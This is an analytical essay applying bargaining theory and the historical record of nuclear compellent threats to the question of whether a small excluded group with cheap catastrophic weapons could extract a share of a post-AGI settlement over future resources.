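# Cheap destructive capability and the bargaining leverage of small excluded groups

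## Bargaining, exclusion and the power to hurt

In bargaining theory, what a party gets from an agreement depends on what it could do without one. Strong parties do well because they can walk away and take what they want. A small group that can cause catastrophic damage at little cost doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because it cannot win a fight, yet those who could easily beat it may still have a reason to give it something. Economists and political scientists developed much of the theory with states and nuclear weapons in mind, and it has recently reappeared in writing about who will control the long-term future.

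Suppose a dominant coalition (the parties strong enough to impose a settlement without anyone else's consent) is about to decide how to use a very large stock of future resources, such as the energy of the Sun and the matter in other star systems. A few hundred people hold values that the coalition rejects. The draft terms give them nothing, which makes them an excluded group. They have no army and no prospect of raising one. Can the coalition safely ignore them?

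### Dividing the long-term future

Discussion of such a settlement usually begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Founders and rulers have always died, and their successors have changed their minds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that AGI could end this, because it would make it feasible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values and to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions of years, plausibly trillions.

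In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how a militarily supreme country, company or allied coalition could use AGI to enforce a constitution of any complexity. The dominant group would train an AGI to enforce the constitution, and design its military and police robots to obey it and to stop anyone from building robots that don't. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single accident could destroy it, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. Several things would have to go right, including the training, since the group must be able to give an AI system a goal and be sure that the system will keep that goal. Forethought nonetheless thinks a global hegemon is reasonably likely in the decades after AGI, and adds that two countries could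 bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* gives the example that one country might gain a billion times as much energy in space as Earth receives from sunlight. Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system.

The simplest share would be a fixed percentage. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a hypothetical agreement on one between the United States and China, and also mentions permits to capture part of the Sun's energy and fractional titles to stars. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a division by location, in which people with ordinary moral views get the Milky Way and a smaller group of utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible, get every other galaxy within reach. Each side ends up with nearly everything it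 wanted. A share could also consist of influence, such as a vote on later decisions, without any property.

The American-Chinese deal shows that a party normally needs a real chance of winning to bargain for a share. In Forethought's example, each power has an even chance of taking over. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would fall back to 1. If each power cares about the order of magnitude of its holdings (formally, if its utility is the logarithm of its resources), it values this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would give each power 5,000, so both should strongly prefer it. The gain from the deal comes entirely from each side's risk of losing, so it shrinks towards zero as one side's victory approaches certainty.

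A faction of a few hundred people inspires no such fear. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, which summarizes the same argument, says that deals tend to reflect mutual benefit when no party knows who will win, and that this changes once they find out. It has long been clear that the faction will not win. Unless the coalition is generous, or wants something the faction has, the faction must rely on bargaining power.

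### Fearon's model

The standard account of bargaining power in conflict comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon asked why two sides ever fight, since war destroys things they both value. Whatever division a war ends in, both would have done better to agree on it beforehand.

Let the prize be worth 1. If it comes to a conflict, the group wins the whole prize with probability *p*, and otherwise the coalition keeps it. The conflict costs the group *k* and the coalition *D*, both measured as fractions of the prize. The group can then expect *p* − *k* from fighting. The coalition can expect 1 − *p* − *D*, so the most it would hand over to avoid a fight is *p* + *D*. Any share *x* for the group such that

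*p* − *k* < *x* < *p* + *D*

leaves both of them better off than fighting would.

A party's reservation value is the least it will accept rather than fight or attack. This is *p* − *k* for the group and 1 − *p* − *D* for the coalition. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both prefer to conflict, and its width is *k* + *D*. In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so neither will accept less. Any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69 is better for both than fighting.

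If a group is certain to lose, *p* is zero and its reservation value is −*k*, so it would rather take nothing than fight. The coalition would still rather give up anything less than *D* than fight. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, concludes that even an actor certain to lose keeps some bargaining power, because its opponent would like to avoid the losses involved in beating it.

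The inequality sets the limits of a deal but does not determine which deal is reached, and those limits include a deal that gives the group nothing. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in their survey *Causes of War*, quote the economist Thomas Schelling's old observation that when each party in a negotiation knows the other's limit, the advantage goes to whoever makes a firm offer first. A dominant coalition drafting a settlement is very well placed to do this. It offers the group nothing, and a group that would rather get nothing than fight accepts. To get more, the group has to change what the coalition expects to happen after such an offer.

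Fearon's result assumes that there is one true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the prize is divisible. He thinks the third assumption usually holds, since states can pay each other or link one issue to another. The United States bought Alaska from Russia, for example, and Mafia families have allocated construction contracts by lottery. Thrones are harder to divide. In 1870, for example, nobody proposed that two princes alternate as king of Spain.

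Galaxies are highly divisible, so the difficulty in the faction's case more likely lies in what it would do with its share. If the coalition regards those uses as an atrocity, then giving the faction a hundredth of the prize is worse for the coalition than simply losing that hundredth. If it is twice as bad, the most that the coalition would concede to a group with no chance of winning falls from *D* to half of *D*. Baliga and Sjöström cite a stronger claim by the economist Christopher Blattman, that pride or ideology can rule out any compromise.

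Two sides can also fail to agree when a bargaining range exists. Fearon gives two main reasons. First, each side has private information and a motive to bluff. If both players in the $100 game are sure they would win, each values fighting at $80 and no split satisfies both. Second, there can be a commitment problem, where one side would have an incentive to break the deal later and the other side can see this coming.

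According to Baliga and Sjöström, whether bargaining can guarantee peace depends on what information is private. If the only secret is how much each side minds fighting, everyone will accept a division in proportion to military strength. If the secret is strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, because weak parties gain by posing as strong ones and only a real risk of war discourages them. A small group that claims to have a terrible hidden weapon is close to the second case.

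### Hurting without winning

In Fearon's model, the damage comes with a war that somebody wins. Schelling had already separated damage from victory in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Force can take things, hold them, and drive people out. It works on a flood as well as on an army because it does not depend on what the other side wants. The power to hurt is the ability to inflict losses on an opponent without being able to defeat it or seize anything. It gains nothing directly. Apart from sport and revenge, its only use is to change somebody's decision, and for that the victim must expect more pain and see a way to avoid it. Two sides' powers to hurt also do not cancel out as opposing armies can, because one side's grief does not reduce the other's.

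For most of history, an enemy generally had to defeat an army before it could use its power to hurt the people behind it. Germany's V-2 rocket could fly over the British army, but it lacked what Schelling calls "a punitive payload worth carrying". Nuclear weapons supplied that payload. In the 1960s, nobody doubted that the Soviet Union could destroy people and buildings in Chicago, even though nobody believed it could capture the city. In the model's terms, *D* could now be huge while *p* stayed at zero.

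A share won by threats differs from a share won by trade. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who cares nothing for animals, and Bob, who cares a great deal about them. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether he agrees or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, which people who trade don't normally think about each other. Forethought concedes that it has not looked into threats closely, and says that little public writing on them exists, partly because writers worry about giving people ideas.

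### What a threat needs

In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, Schelling sorts threats by their purpose. Deterrence is a threat meant to stop someone from acting, while compellence, a word he introduced, is a threat meant to make someone act, for instance by handing something over. A driver who parks across a road is using deterrence. He can sit there indefinitely, and whoever is coming decides whether to crash. A driver who wants the parked car to move has to drive too fast to stop, while leaving the other driver just enough time to get out of the way. Compellence therefore needs a deadline. The person making the threat also has to specify how much the other side must do, which isn't necessary when the demand is to stay put.

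An excluded group that demands a share is engaged in compellence. It might prefer to call this deterrence ("do not shut us out"). That description is arguable before the coalition has agreed on anything, but it is harder to sustain once the settlement is in force, because the coalition would then have to undo something. Schelling notes that a threat to make an opponent stop what it is already doing has some of the character of compellence.

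Both sorts of threat require an assurance, a believable promise that the harm will not come if the victim complies. "One more step and I shoot" gives the listener a reason to stop only if he believes that he won't be shot if he does. Compellence makes the assurance harder to give, because an opponent who retreats a mile wants to know that he won't be told to retreat another. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, remarks that few military officers see killing and dying as a form of communication. On Schelling's account, though, a coercer has to communicate, or the victim cannot tell what would make the violence stop.

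A threat needs a capability, a reason to carry it out, a demand that the victim knows, and a believable promise to stop. Capability alone gives little leverage. Schelling takes an example from Joseph Conrad's *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist who supplies anarchists walks past the London police with explosives in his jacket and his hand on the trigger. The chemist explains that the police leave him alone because they believe he would use the explosives, not just because he has them.

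The faction is in a worse position than the chemist. He wants only that the police keep their distance, which they can do by doing nothing, while the faction needs the coalition to hand over a share. If the coalition refuses, the faction loses *k* by attacking and still gets no share, so the coalition may well expect it not to attack. The faction also has to tell the coalition how much to hand over, by when, and to whom. People who can build a weapon once can usually build it again, so a settlement meant to last for millions of years would need a promise not to attack that lasts as long.

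### What "cheap" means

The original preface to *Arms and Influence*, reprinted in Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026), observes that destroying is easier than creating. A house takes several man-years to build, but a delinquent with the price of a box of matches can burn it down in an hour. He needs hardly any skill and no help. In this report, damage is cheap when it takes little money, skill and time, and few people, per unit of harm.

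Money, skill, people and time do not substitute freely for one another. Schelling points out that ice picks could do most of what nuclear weapons can against a defenceless population, without straining the American economy. Ice picks cost little and need no skill, but killing with them on that scale takes a great many people and a long time, so they are useless to a faction of a few hundred. Nuclear weapons have the opposite requirements. Schelling claims in the preface that a country can destroy more with twenty billion dollars of them than it can create with twenty billion dollars of foreign investment. The cost per unit of damage is low, but the total is still twenty billion dollars. A small group has to consider the smallest total outlay that would cause a catastrophe, and its limit will be set by whichever of the four resources it is shortest of.

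The group's own cost, *k*, can also be high even when the means of destruction are cheap, because it includes the consequences for the group's members, such as prison, retaliation or death in the attack. The delinquent's matches cost almost nothing, for example, but he may go to prison for arson.

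## How cheap damage becomes a claim on a share

A cheap and highly destructive weapon changes a group's position in two ways. The group would sacrifice less by attacking, which affects whether it would really attack. The coalition would lose more in an attack, which affects how much it would give up to avoid one. These two effects are distinct in Fearon's model, though they are easy to confuse.

In this example, a group has a one per cent chance of winning the whole prize in a conflict, so *p* = 0.01. With its old weapons, the group's losses from an attack would equal 0.20 of the prize and the coalition's would equal 0.01. New weapons cut the group's losses to 0.005 and raise the coalition's to 0.40. The numbers here and in the later examples are illustrations, not estimates for any real group.

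| Weapons | Group's cost *k* | Coalition's loss *D* | Least the group accepts (*p* − *k*) | Most the coalition concedes (*p* + *D*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.20 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Cheaper only | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| More destructive only | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.19 | 0.41 |
| Both | 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.005 | 0.41 |

The group's reservation value rises only from −0.19 to 0.005, but that takes it above zero, so the group, which used to prefer getting nothing, now very slightly prefers attacking. The change comes entirely from the lower cost of attacking, but it depends on the one per cent chance of winning. A group certain to lose would still prefer getting nothing, however cheap its weapons became.

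The extra damage alone raises the most that the coalition would concede from 0.02 to 0.41 of the prize. The coalition now has much more to lose by giving the group nothing, but it won't necessarily concede much more. If it can make a single final offer, it might remove the danger by offering slightly more than 0.005, which the group does better to accept. If the group can make the final offer, it can ask for almost 0.41.

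*D* and *k* are both fractions of the prize, so they can be very small when the prize is the long-term future. Suppose the coalition values resources in proportion to their quantity and expects to own a billion times as much as everyone owns today. If an attack destroyed half of present wealth and did no lasting harm, the coalition would lose about half a billionth of the prize. It would concede at most that fraction to prevent the attack, though that is still half of present wealth. *D* can approach 0.40 only if the attack could permanently reduce what the coalition ends up with, for instance by keeping people from ever leaving Earth. A larger prize also makes *k* smaller, because a penalty such as a prison sentence is minor compared with a one per cent chance at several galaxies.

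### Nash's variable threats

The mathematician John Nash had already proposed a way to pick one deal from the bargaining range. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a seminar on his Nobel Prize, recounts that he found it as an undergraduate, in a paper for an economics course. Nash wanted a solution to meet four conditions. It should waste no possible gains, treat players in identical positions identically, not depend on the scale used for each player's satisfaction, and not change when options the players would not have chosen are removed. The only rule that meets all four picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two players' gains, each measured from what that player would get if talks failed. When the players can pay each other freely in something like money, they split the total gain equally.

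In this first version, nobody can change what happens if talks fail. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role. Each player first commits to what it will do if they fail to agree. Then they bargain, and if they reach no agreement, both must carry out their threats.

The arithmetic is simple if the players can transfer payoffs to each other, as Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, explain. Let *s* be the most that the two players can get together, and let π₁ and π₂ be what they would get if both carried out their threats. Each receives its failure payoff plus half of the gain from agreeing, so player 1 gets

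π₁ + ½(*s* − π₁ − π₂) = ½*s* + ½(π₁ − π₂).

Only the difference between the two sides' failure payoffs matters. A threat is therefore worth making if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than the side making it, even if both would end up far worse off.

Now apply this to a group that contributes nothing. The coalition can produce a pie of size *V* without it, and the group cannot seize any of the pie. If the group threatens nothing, the failure payoffs are 0 for the group and *V* for the coalition, and the formula gives the group nothing. If it threatens to attack, they are −*k* and *V* − *D*, and the group's share is

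½*V* + ½(−*k* − (*V* − *D*)) = (*D* − *k*)/2.

When this is negative, the group does better to make no threat, and gets nothing. The size of the pie does not appear in the formula. For a group that is certain to lose, Fearon's bargaining range runs from −*k* to *D*, and its midpoint is (*D* − *k*)/2.

Let the pie be 100 and the damage *D* be 40. If the group would lose 30 by attacking, it gets 5. If it would lose only 2, it gets 19. In the second case, if the two sides failed to agree, the group would have −2 and the coalition 60, a total of 58. Agreement raises the total to 100, and each side takes half of the extra 42, so the group ends with 19 and the coalition with 81. A party's threat value is the part of its share that comes from what it could do to others if no agreement were reached. For this group, that is the whole 19.

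Cutting the cost of an attack from 30 to 2 adds 14 to the group's share, but cutting it from 2 to nothing would add only 1. Once an attack is cheap relative to the damage it does, making it cheaper adds little leverage, and any substantial further gain has to come from doing more damage.

So far the coalition just absorbs the attack. Suppose instead that it would retaliate, which would cost the group a further *R* and the coalition a further *r*. The share becomes

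(*D* − *k* − *R* + *r*)/2.

With *k* = 2, *R* = 30 and *r* = 5, the group gets 6.5. Retaliation removes about two thirds of its share, and a group that nobody could identify would keep that part. The coalition's loss from retaliating has a plus sign because a threat to retaliate is weaker when carrying it out would also hurt the coalition. The formula needs no new term for harm that an attack does to the group's members, because *k* already includes it.

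In Nash's theory, the strong can make threats just as the weak can. If the coalition could commit itself to strike the group whether or not the group attacked, a harmless group would end up with −12.5 and would have to pay the coalition to leave it alone. An armed group still gets 6.5. The weapon is therefore still worth 19 to the group, but 12.5 of that now only offsets the coalition's threat.

These examples also assume that the coalition loses exactly one unit for each unit the group receives. If the coalition abhors the group's plans and counts each unit as a loss of two, maximizing the product of the gains gives the group 9 instead of 19 (with *k* = 2 and no retaliation).

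### When the victims are many

Some members of a dominant coalition might defect. In 1963, John Harsanyi extended Nash's variable threats to any number of players, but his procedure was complicated. Kohlberg and Neyman reach the same solution from five axioms and give a much simpler formula for it.

In the formula, each subset of the players acts as one player against everyone else, who also act as one player. A subset's threat power is the largest lead in total payoff that it can guarantee over everyone else. A player's value is the average threat power of the subsets that include the player, averaged first within each subset size and then across sizes. With two players, this is Nash's solution again. The new axiom, called balanced threats, is roughly that if no subset can guarantee a lead over the rest, nobody should be able to extract anything.

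The economist Lloyd Shapley's older measure considers only how much each subset of players can secure for itself when everyone else does their worst. It ignores how much the others would lose by doing so. Kohlberg and Neyman give an example in which a threat becomes more damaging to the player who makes it. That player's value drops from 3 to 2.5 under Harsanyi's method but stays the same under Shapley's. Only Harsanyi's method suits a theory of cheap weapons, because the theory has to account for what players lose by carrying out their own threats.

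One of their examples concerns a corrupt official. A large number of firms each want approval for a project worth 1. The official produces nothing, and can only approve all the projects or block them all. This position is worth about a quarter of the firms' total output. Suppose a fraction *x* of the firms side with the official. If the projects go ahead, this side gets a share *x* of the output and the other firms get 1 − *x*, so its lead is 2*x* − 1. If *x* is less than half, the lead is negative, and the official can raise it to zero by blocking everything. Threat power is therefore zero when *x* is below a half and 2*x* − 1 above it, and its average over all values of *x* is ¼.

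If the official could instead approve or block each project separately, the position would be worth half the total output. A blanket threat is worth less because it also hurts anyone who sides with the person making it. An uncontrolled pathogen is a blanket threat, since it can't be kept from harming the coalition members who wanted to concede. Cutting off one country's electricity is more selective. On this theory, selective damage gains a larger share than blanket damage of the same total size.

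The official in this example risks nothing by blocking. In an earlier working paper, Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, add an expected punishment equal to a fraction *c* of the lost output. The value then falls from a quarter to (1 − *c*)²/4. If *c* is one half, the official can expect about 6 per cent of the output instead of 25. (Two officials who must both approve can expect 42 per cent between them, so leverage grows when several parties can each ruin everything.)

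The same averaging can replace the two-party formula in the example with a pie of 100. If the damage of 40 falls evenly on a very large number of members who bargain separately, the group's share is (*D* − *k*)²/4*D*. When *k* is 2, this is about 9, compared with 19 under the two-party formula. When *k* is 30, it is about 0.6, compared with 5. The group's share is smaller in both cases, and it falls by a larger proportion as *k* rises. In this model, a coalition therefore gives up more if it bargains as a single bloc, although it may also be better at organizing retaliation.

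Kohlberg and Neyman describe the value as an assessment of a player's position before the game begins, or as what an arbitrator might decide. Most groups that threaten catastrophe will not find an arbitrator willing to assign a value to the threat. The numbers measure how tempting it is to make threats, and do not predict what anyone would receive.

### If nobody is bound by a threat

All these shares depend on the assumption that a party must carry out its threat if talks fail. In a passage that Kuhn and colleagues quote, Nash writes that executing a threat generally "will not be something A would want to do, just of itself". His theory therefore needs an umpire who enforces threats as well as contracts.

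Another small game from Kohlberg and Neyman shows how much depends on the umpire. One player can either cooperate or wreck the game. If she wrecks it, both get nothing. If she cooperates, the other player chooses whether she gets 1 and he gets 5, or she gets 2 and he gets 4. Nash's solution gives them 3 each, because he gives her part of his payoff in return for not wrecking the game. If she can't bind herself to wrecking it, he knows she will cooperate, since 1 is better than nothing, and he takes 5 and leaves her 1.

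The excluded group has no reason to attack after a refusal, since attacking would take it from 0 to −2, and so its share falls from 19 to nothing. But the threat of retaliation has the same weakness, since retaliating would leave the coalition 5 worse off and undo none of the damage. The group gets 19 if only it can commit to carrying out its threat, and nothing if only the coalition can. Committing is probably easier for the coalition, because it has laws, standing forces and perhaps AI systems that enforce its constitution, while the group has a few hundred people who may change their minds.

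Nash also lets the parties commit to what they will do if talks fail, but not to the minimum they will accept. If the coalition could visibly commit in advance to never giving the group a share, the group would have no reason to commit to an attack, so the result would depend on who committed first.

Game theorists have since revisited these assumptions. Mao (1993), in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, points out that committing to a threat is in principle voluntary, and extends the model so that players choose whether to commit. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, give a stronger justification for selecting Nash's solution from the several equilibria of his two-stage game. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, depart further from Nash. They still measure gains from what each individual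 would get if bargaining failed, but they treat coalitions' threats as constraints that a deal must satisfy and that do not otherwise affect the split.

Under that second treatment, a deal must give the excluded group at least the −2 it would get from attacking, so a deal that gives it nothing meets that condition. The weapon is worth 19 if the attack is the starting point for splitting the gains, and nothing if it only sets a minimum. Treating the attack as the starting point seems right for a group that is bound to attack, while treating it as a minimum seems closer to the truth for a group that would have to decide afresh after a refusal.

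### Fighting and bargaining together

*The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev 2003) shows that threats can have value even without an umpire, because the parties may be able to hurt each other and keep talking.

In Slantchev's model, two states divide a flow of benefits and take turns making offers. Whenever one rejects an offer, both decide whether to fight for a round before the next offer. Slantchev makes fighting as unattractive as he can. It brings losses and no gains, neither side can win outright, and each knows everything about the other. Peace is always a possible equilibrium, but in other equilibria the two sides fight for several rounds and then accept a settlement that was available from the start.

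The two sides fight because of what each expects to happen if it stops. Suppose both expect that whichever side fails to fight, or makes a serious offer too soon, will get the worst settlement it could be made to accept. Each would then rather take the losses of another round than give in, so both carry out their threats even though no one forces them to.

Slantchev separates two abilities that most theories of war combine. A state's ability to bear losses sets the lower limit of the settlements it might end up with, and its ability to inflict losses sets the upper limit. Cheap destructive weapons mainly improve the ability to inflict losses, so a few hundred people who have one may still be very easy to hurt.

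Both sides start with something in this model. In this example, the group has 1 out of 100 and the coalition has 99. In each round of fighting, the group can push the coalition down to 59, and the coalition can push the group down to nothing. If both are equally and extremely patient, Slantchev's formulas allow settlements that give the group anything from about 0.5 to about 21. The upper limit is the group's original 1 plus half of the 40 that it can make the coalition lose, and is close to the 19 from Nash's theory. Nash's theory picks out only that number, but here it is one of many possible outcomes, including a peaceful one in which the group keeps its 1. Slantchev accepts that so many equilibria make his model hard to test.

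The upper limit also depends on how patient each side is. If the group values a payoff one round away at 90 per cent of the same payoff now, while the coalition values it at 99 per cent, the limit falls from about 21 to about 4. A coalition planning for millions of years can presumably wait longer than a faction in hiding.

Slantchev uses several historical cases to check whether the model is plausible, but does not claim that they prove it. In 1940, Germany had destroyed France's ability to do serious harm on the battlefield, but the French government could still have fled to Algiers and fought on from there. Hitler wanted to avoid that, so he promised not to take the French fleet for use in the war. In the summer of 1945, Japan still had more than two million men under arms. Its military leaders did not expect to win, but hoped that an American invasion would be bloody enough to get them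 better terms. On Slantchev's reading, they gave up this hope when the Soviet Union entered the war and Japan's supposedly elite army in Manchuria collapsed. North Vietnam successfully used a similar strategy against the United States.

He concludes that taking away an enemy's power to hurt also weakens its bargaining position. He thinks NATO's air campaign over Kosovo succeeded partly because it gave Yugoslavia so few chances to kill NATO soldiers. A ground invasion would have given it more chances, even if NATO had been certain to win. This is an argument for denial, which means making an attack impossible or useless instead of threatening to punish it. In the Nash example with *k* = 2 and no retaliation, defences that halved *D* from 40 to 20 would cut the group's share from 19 to 9.

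France, Japan and North Vietnam could all expect to do more damage the following month, but a group with one catastrophic weapon has nothing left to threaten with after using it. Before the attack, it has the credibility problem that Nash's umpire was supposed to solve. Cheapness helps in a way that (*D* − *k*)/2 leaves out, because a group that can afford ten attacks can carry out one and still have nine to bargain with.

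## Why threats of destruction deter better than they compel

Since 1945, nuclear states have been able to do terrible damage to their opponents without defeating them first, so their record is a good test of what that ability can win. Pakistan is a fairly typical case. Perkovich (2017), in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, observes that its arsenal deters India from major attacks on the Pakistani heartland but hasn't won it any land or diplomatic concessions.

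Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) argue in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* that a compellent threat is more likely to work if the challenger could credibly threaten to seize what it wants, and if carrying out the threat would do it little harm. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition.

A state whose army can seize a province can credibly demand it, because a target that refuses would still lose the province, only later and after a war. A nuclear attack can destroy the province, but it can't occupy it or capture a wanted terrorist. Nuclear states often have conventional forces that could do these things. If the threat of those forces doesn't frighten the target, a nuclear threat, which is less believable, probably won't either.

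A nuclear attack would also harm the attacker far more than paying for the warhead did. Other countries would condemn a state that used nuclear weapons to gain something, and might impose sanctions on it or fight it. Some would build nuclear weapons of their own. Sechser and Fuhrmann add, in a 2017 book that Perkovich reviews, that challengers usually have less at stake than their targets, since people take greater risks to keep what they have than to gain something new.

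In Fearon's model, *p* is high when a state can seize the prize, and *k* is low when attacking would do it little harm. When a state uses nuclear weapons to pursue a gain, *p* is close to zero and *k* is large, so the target expects the state to back down. But a state facing conquest is about to lose nearly everything whatever it does, so sanctions give it little reason not to strike back.

### The record of 210 threats

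Sechser and Fuhrmann tested their argument on 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001. Sechser (2011) explains in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* how he collected them. In each case, one state explicitly demanded that another change the status quo in some material way, and backed the demand with a threat of military force. He includes bluffs but leaves out threats between states already at war and all threats to or from rebels and terrorists, so his data contain nothing that resembles an excluded group.

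Perkovich reports that threats by nuclear states succeeded 20 per cent of the time, meaning that the target met the demands without the state having to use force. Other states succeeded 32 per cent of the time. When only the state making the threat had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 per cent. For example, Britain had to fight after its threats did not get Argentina out of the Falkland Islands in 1982, and the United States had to fight after its threats did not get Iraq out of Kuwait in 1990.

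These percentages rest on few cases. Nuclear states made 50 of the threats and succeeded with 10. Three of those successes come from a single event, in which the United States, Britain and France made Serbia withdraw its heavy artillery from Sarajevo. Even if all 50 threats were independent, 10 successes would be compatible with an underlying success rate of about 11 to 33 per cent. Sechser and Fuhrmann also examined 348 territorial disputes, including those in which no one had made a threat. Nuclear states won concessions in 35 per cent of them and other states in 36 per cent.

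Nuclear states could look ineffective because they save their threats for the hardest cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann say their result holds after they account for this sort of selection. Kyle Beardsley, reviewing the book in Trager, Beardsley and colleagues (2020), *Roundtable XI-15*, thinks they missed a more important kind. States that have struggled to get their way, or that want more than others do, may be more likely to build nuclear weapons, and they might have done even worse without them. He adds that failing to find an effect does not show that there is none.

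### Stronger challengers ask for more

A success rate can also be a poor measure of leverage. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models a challenger that makes a single demand without knowing how much the target is willing to suffer. A larger demand brings more if the target accepts it, but the target is more likely to refuse and fight. Sechser finds that greater military power leads challengers to make riskier demands, so stronger challengers may fail more often.

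For example, suppose a challenger has an even chance of winning the whole prize in a war. The target would lose either 0.05 or 0.25 of the prize by fighting, and the challenger thinks these equally likely. The target will always accept a demand for 0.55, but it will accept a demand for 0.75 only if it would lose 0.25 by fighting. A challenger that would itself lose 0.25 in a war does best to ask for 0.55, and always gets it. A stronger challenger that would lose only 0.05 does better to ask for 0.75. Its demand succeeds only half the time, but it averages 0.60, counting the wars that follow when the target refuses.

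In 1939, Stalin demanded bases and territory from Finland. He was confident the Finns would not dare resist, and he budged little from his original terms. The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland ceded more than he had first asked for. By Sechser's definition, the threat failed because Finland gave up territory only after a war.

Sechser's theory also implies that challengers ask for less when they believe a target is determined, so threats against determined targets should succeed more often. This weakens the inference that he and Fuhrmann draw from success rates. The theory also suggests that if cheap weapons reduce what a group would lose by attacking, the group may demand more and the coalition may refuse more often. The model assumes that a refusal leads to war, so it can't show that the group would really attack, but a group that meant its threats would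 carry out more of them.

### Does a larger arsenal help?

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same issue. He starts from brinkmanship, in which each side raises the risk of nuclear war until one gives in, though neither has to choose war. A larger arsenal reduces what a state expects to lose in such a war, so the state can tolerate more risk. Suppose winning a crisis is worth 10 to each side and giving in is worth nothing. A state that would lose 100 in a nuclear war will accept a risk of up to about 9 per cent, while one that would lose 200 will accept only about 5 per cent.

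Kroenig studied 52 pairs of opposing nuclear states in 20 crises and found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter in his later book, he reports that states with more nuclear weapons were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins and colleagues reanalysed the earlier study and found that the result disappears under other reasonable ways of coding the cases and modelling the data.

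Kroenig criticized Sechser and Fuhrmann's work just as sharply in a blog post. He argued that something must be wrong with their data, because it seems to show that weaker states are better at coercion, which contradicts two thousand years of thinking about power. A possible answer, from Sechser's bargaining theory, is that weak states succeed more often because they ask for less. Kroenig's other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that everyone has known since 1960 that nuclear threats are hard to believe, and that the interesting question is how states make them believable anyway.

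The two results can both be true. CNAS (2014), a Washington think tank, suggests that nuclear weapons may be poor tools of coercion in general, but that superiority still matters in a crisis between two nuclear states, where the risk of war is already high. An excluded group facing a dominant coalition would almost certainly be the weaker party. It might still tolerate more risk than the coalition if it expects to gain a galaxy and has little to lose. Brinkmanship would also partly solve the group's credibility problem, because the group could threaten to make a catastrophe more likely without having to deliberately cause one if the coalition refused. But the group would need a danger that it could raise gradually and then lower when the coalition gave in.

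### Threats that come as a surprise

Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both sides of this debate have drawn the wrong lesson. An earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb*, shows that most of the disputed cases contain no nuclear threat. They find that only 6 of the 50 threats by nuclear states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data involved a nuclear threat, as did 17 per cent of Kroenig's cases. They found only ten cases since 1945 in which a state backed a demand to change the status quo with an open or implied nuclear threat.

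| Year | Threat | Demand | Did the target foresee a nuclear threat? | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States to Japan | Surrender | No | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union to Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal region | No | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union to Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Yes | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union to Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Yes | No |
| 1962 | United States to Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Partly | Yes |
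| 1969 (June) | Soviet Union to China | Resume border talks | Yes | No |
| 1969 (August) | Soviet Union to China | Resume border talks | Yes | Yes |
| 1969 (October) | United States to Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Yes | No |
| 1973 | United States to Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | No | No |
| 2001–02 | India to Pakistan | Stop supporting terrorists | Yes | No |

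According to Downes and Glaser, the effect of a nuclear advantage depends on whether the target could have stayed out of the crisis. A state that sees a nuclear threat coming and cares little about the issue gives in early. The states that remain are therefore determined or well armed, and the size of the arsenals no longer predicts who will win, because both sides have already taken it into account. The outcome depends on what each side then does to show how much it cares. If the threat comes as a surprise, the target hasn't taken the arsenals into account, so a large advantage should help the challenger.

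Japan in 1945 is the clearest case of surprise, since its leaders did not know the atomic bomb existed. Historians still disagree about whether the bombs or the Soviet attack, which Slantchev emphasizes, did more to cause the surrender. In 1962, Khrushchev expected to have his missiles working in Cuba before the Americans noticed them. He withdrew them, but Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

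The Chinese foresaw a nuclear threat in 1969. They ignored Soviet bombers practising attacks on models of Chinese nuclear sites. They agreed to talk after Soviet diplomats asked other governments, including the American one, how they would react to a real attack, and the director of the CIA leaked the news. But they conceded nothing about the border.

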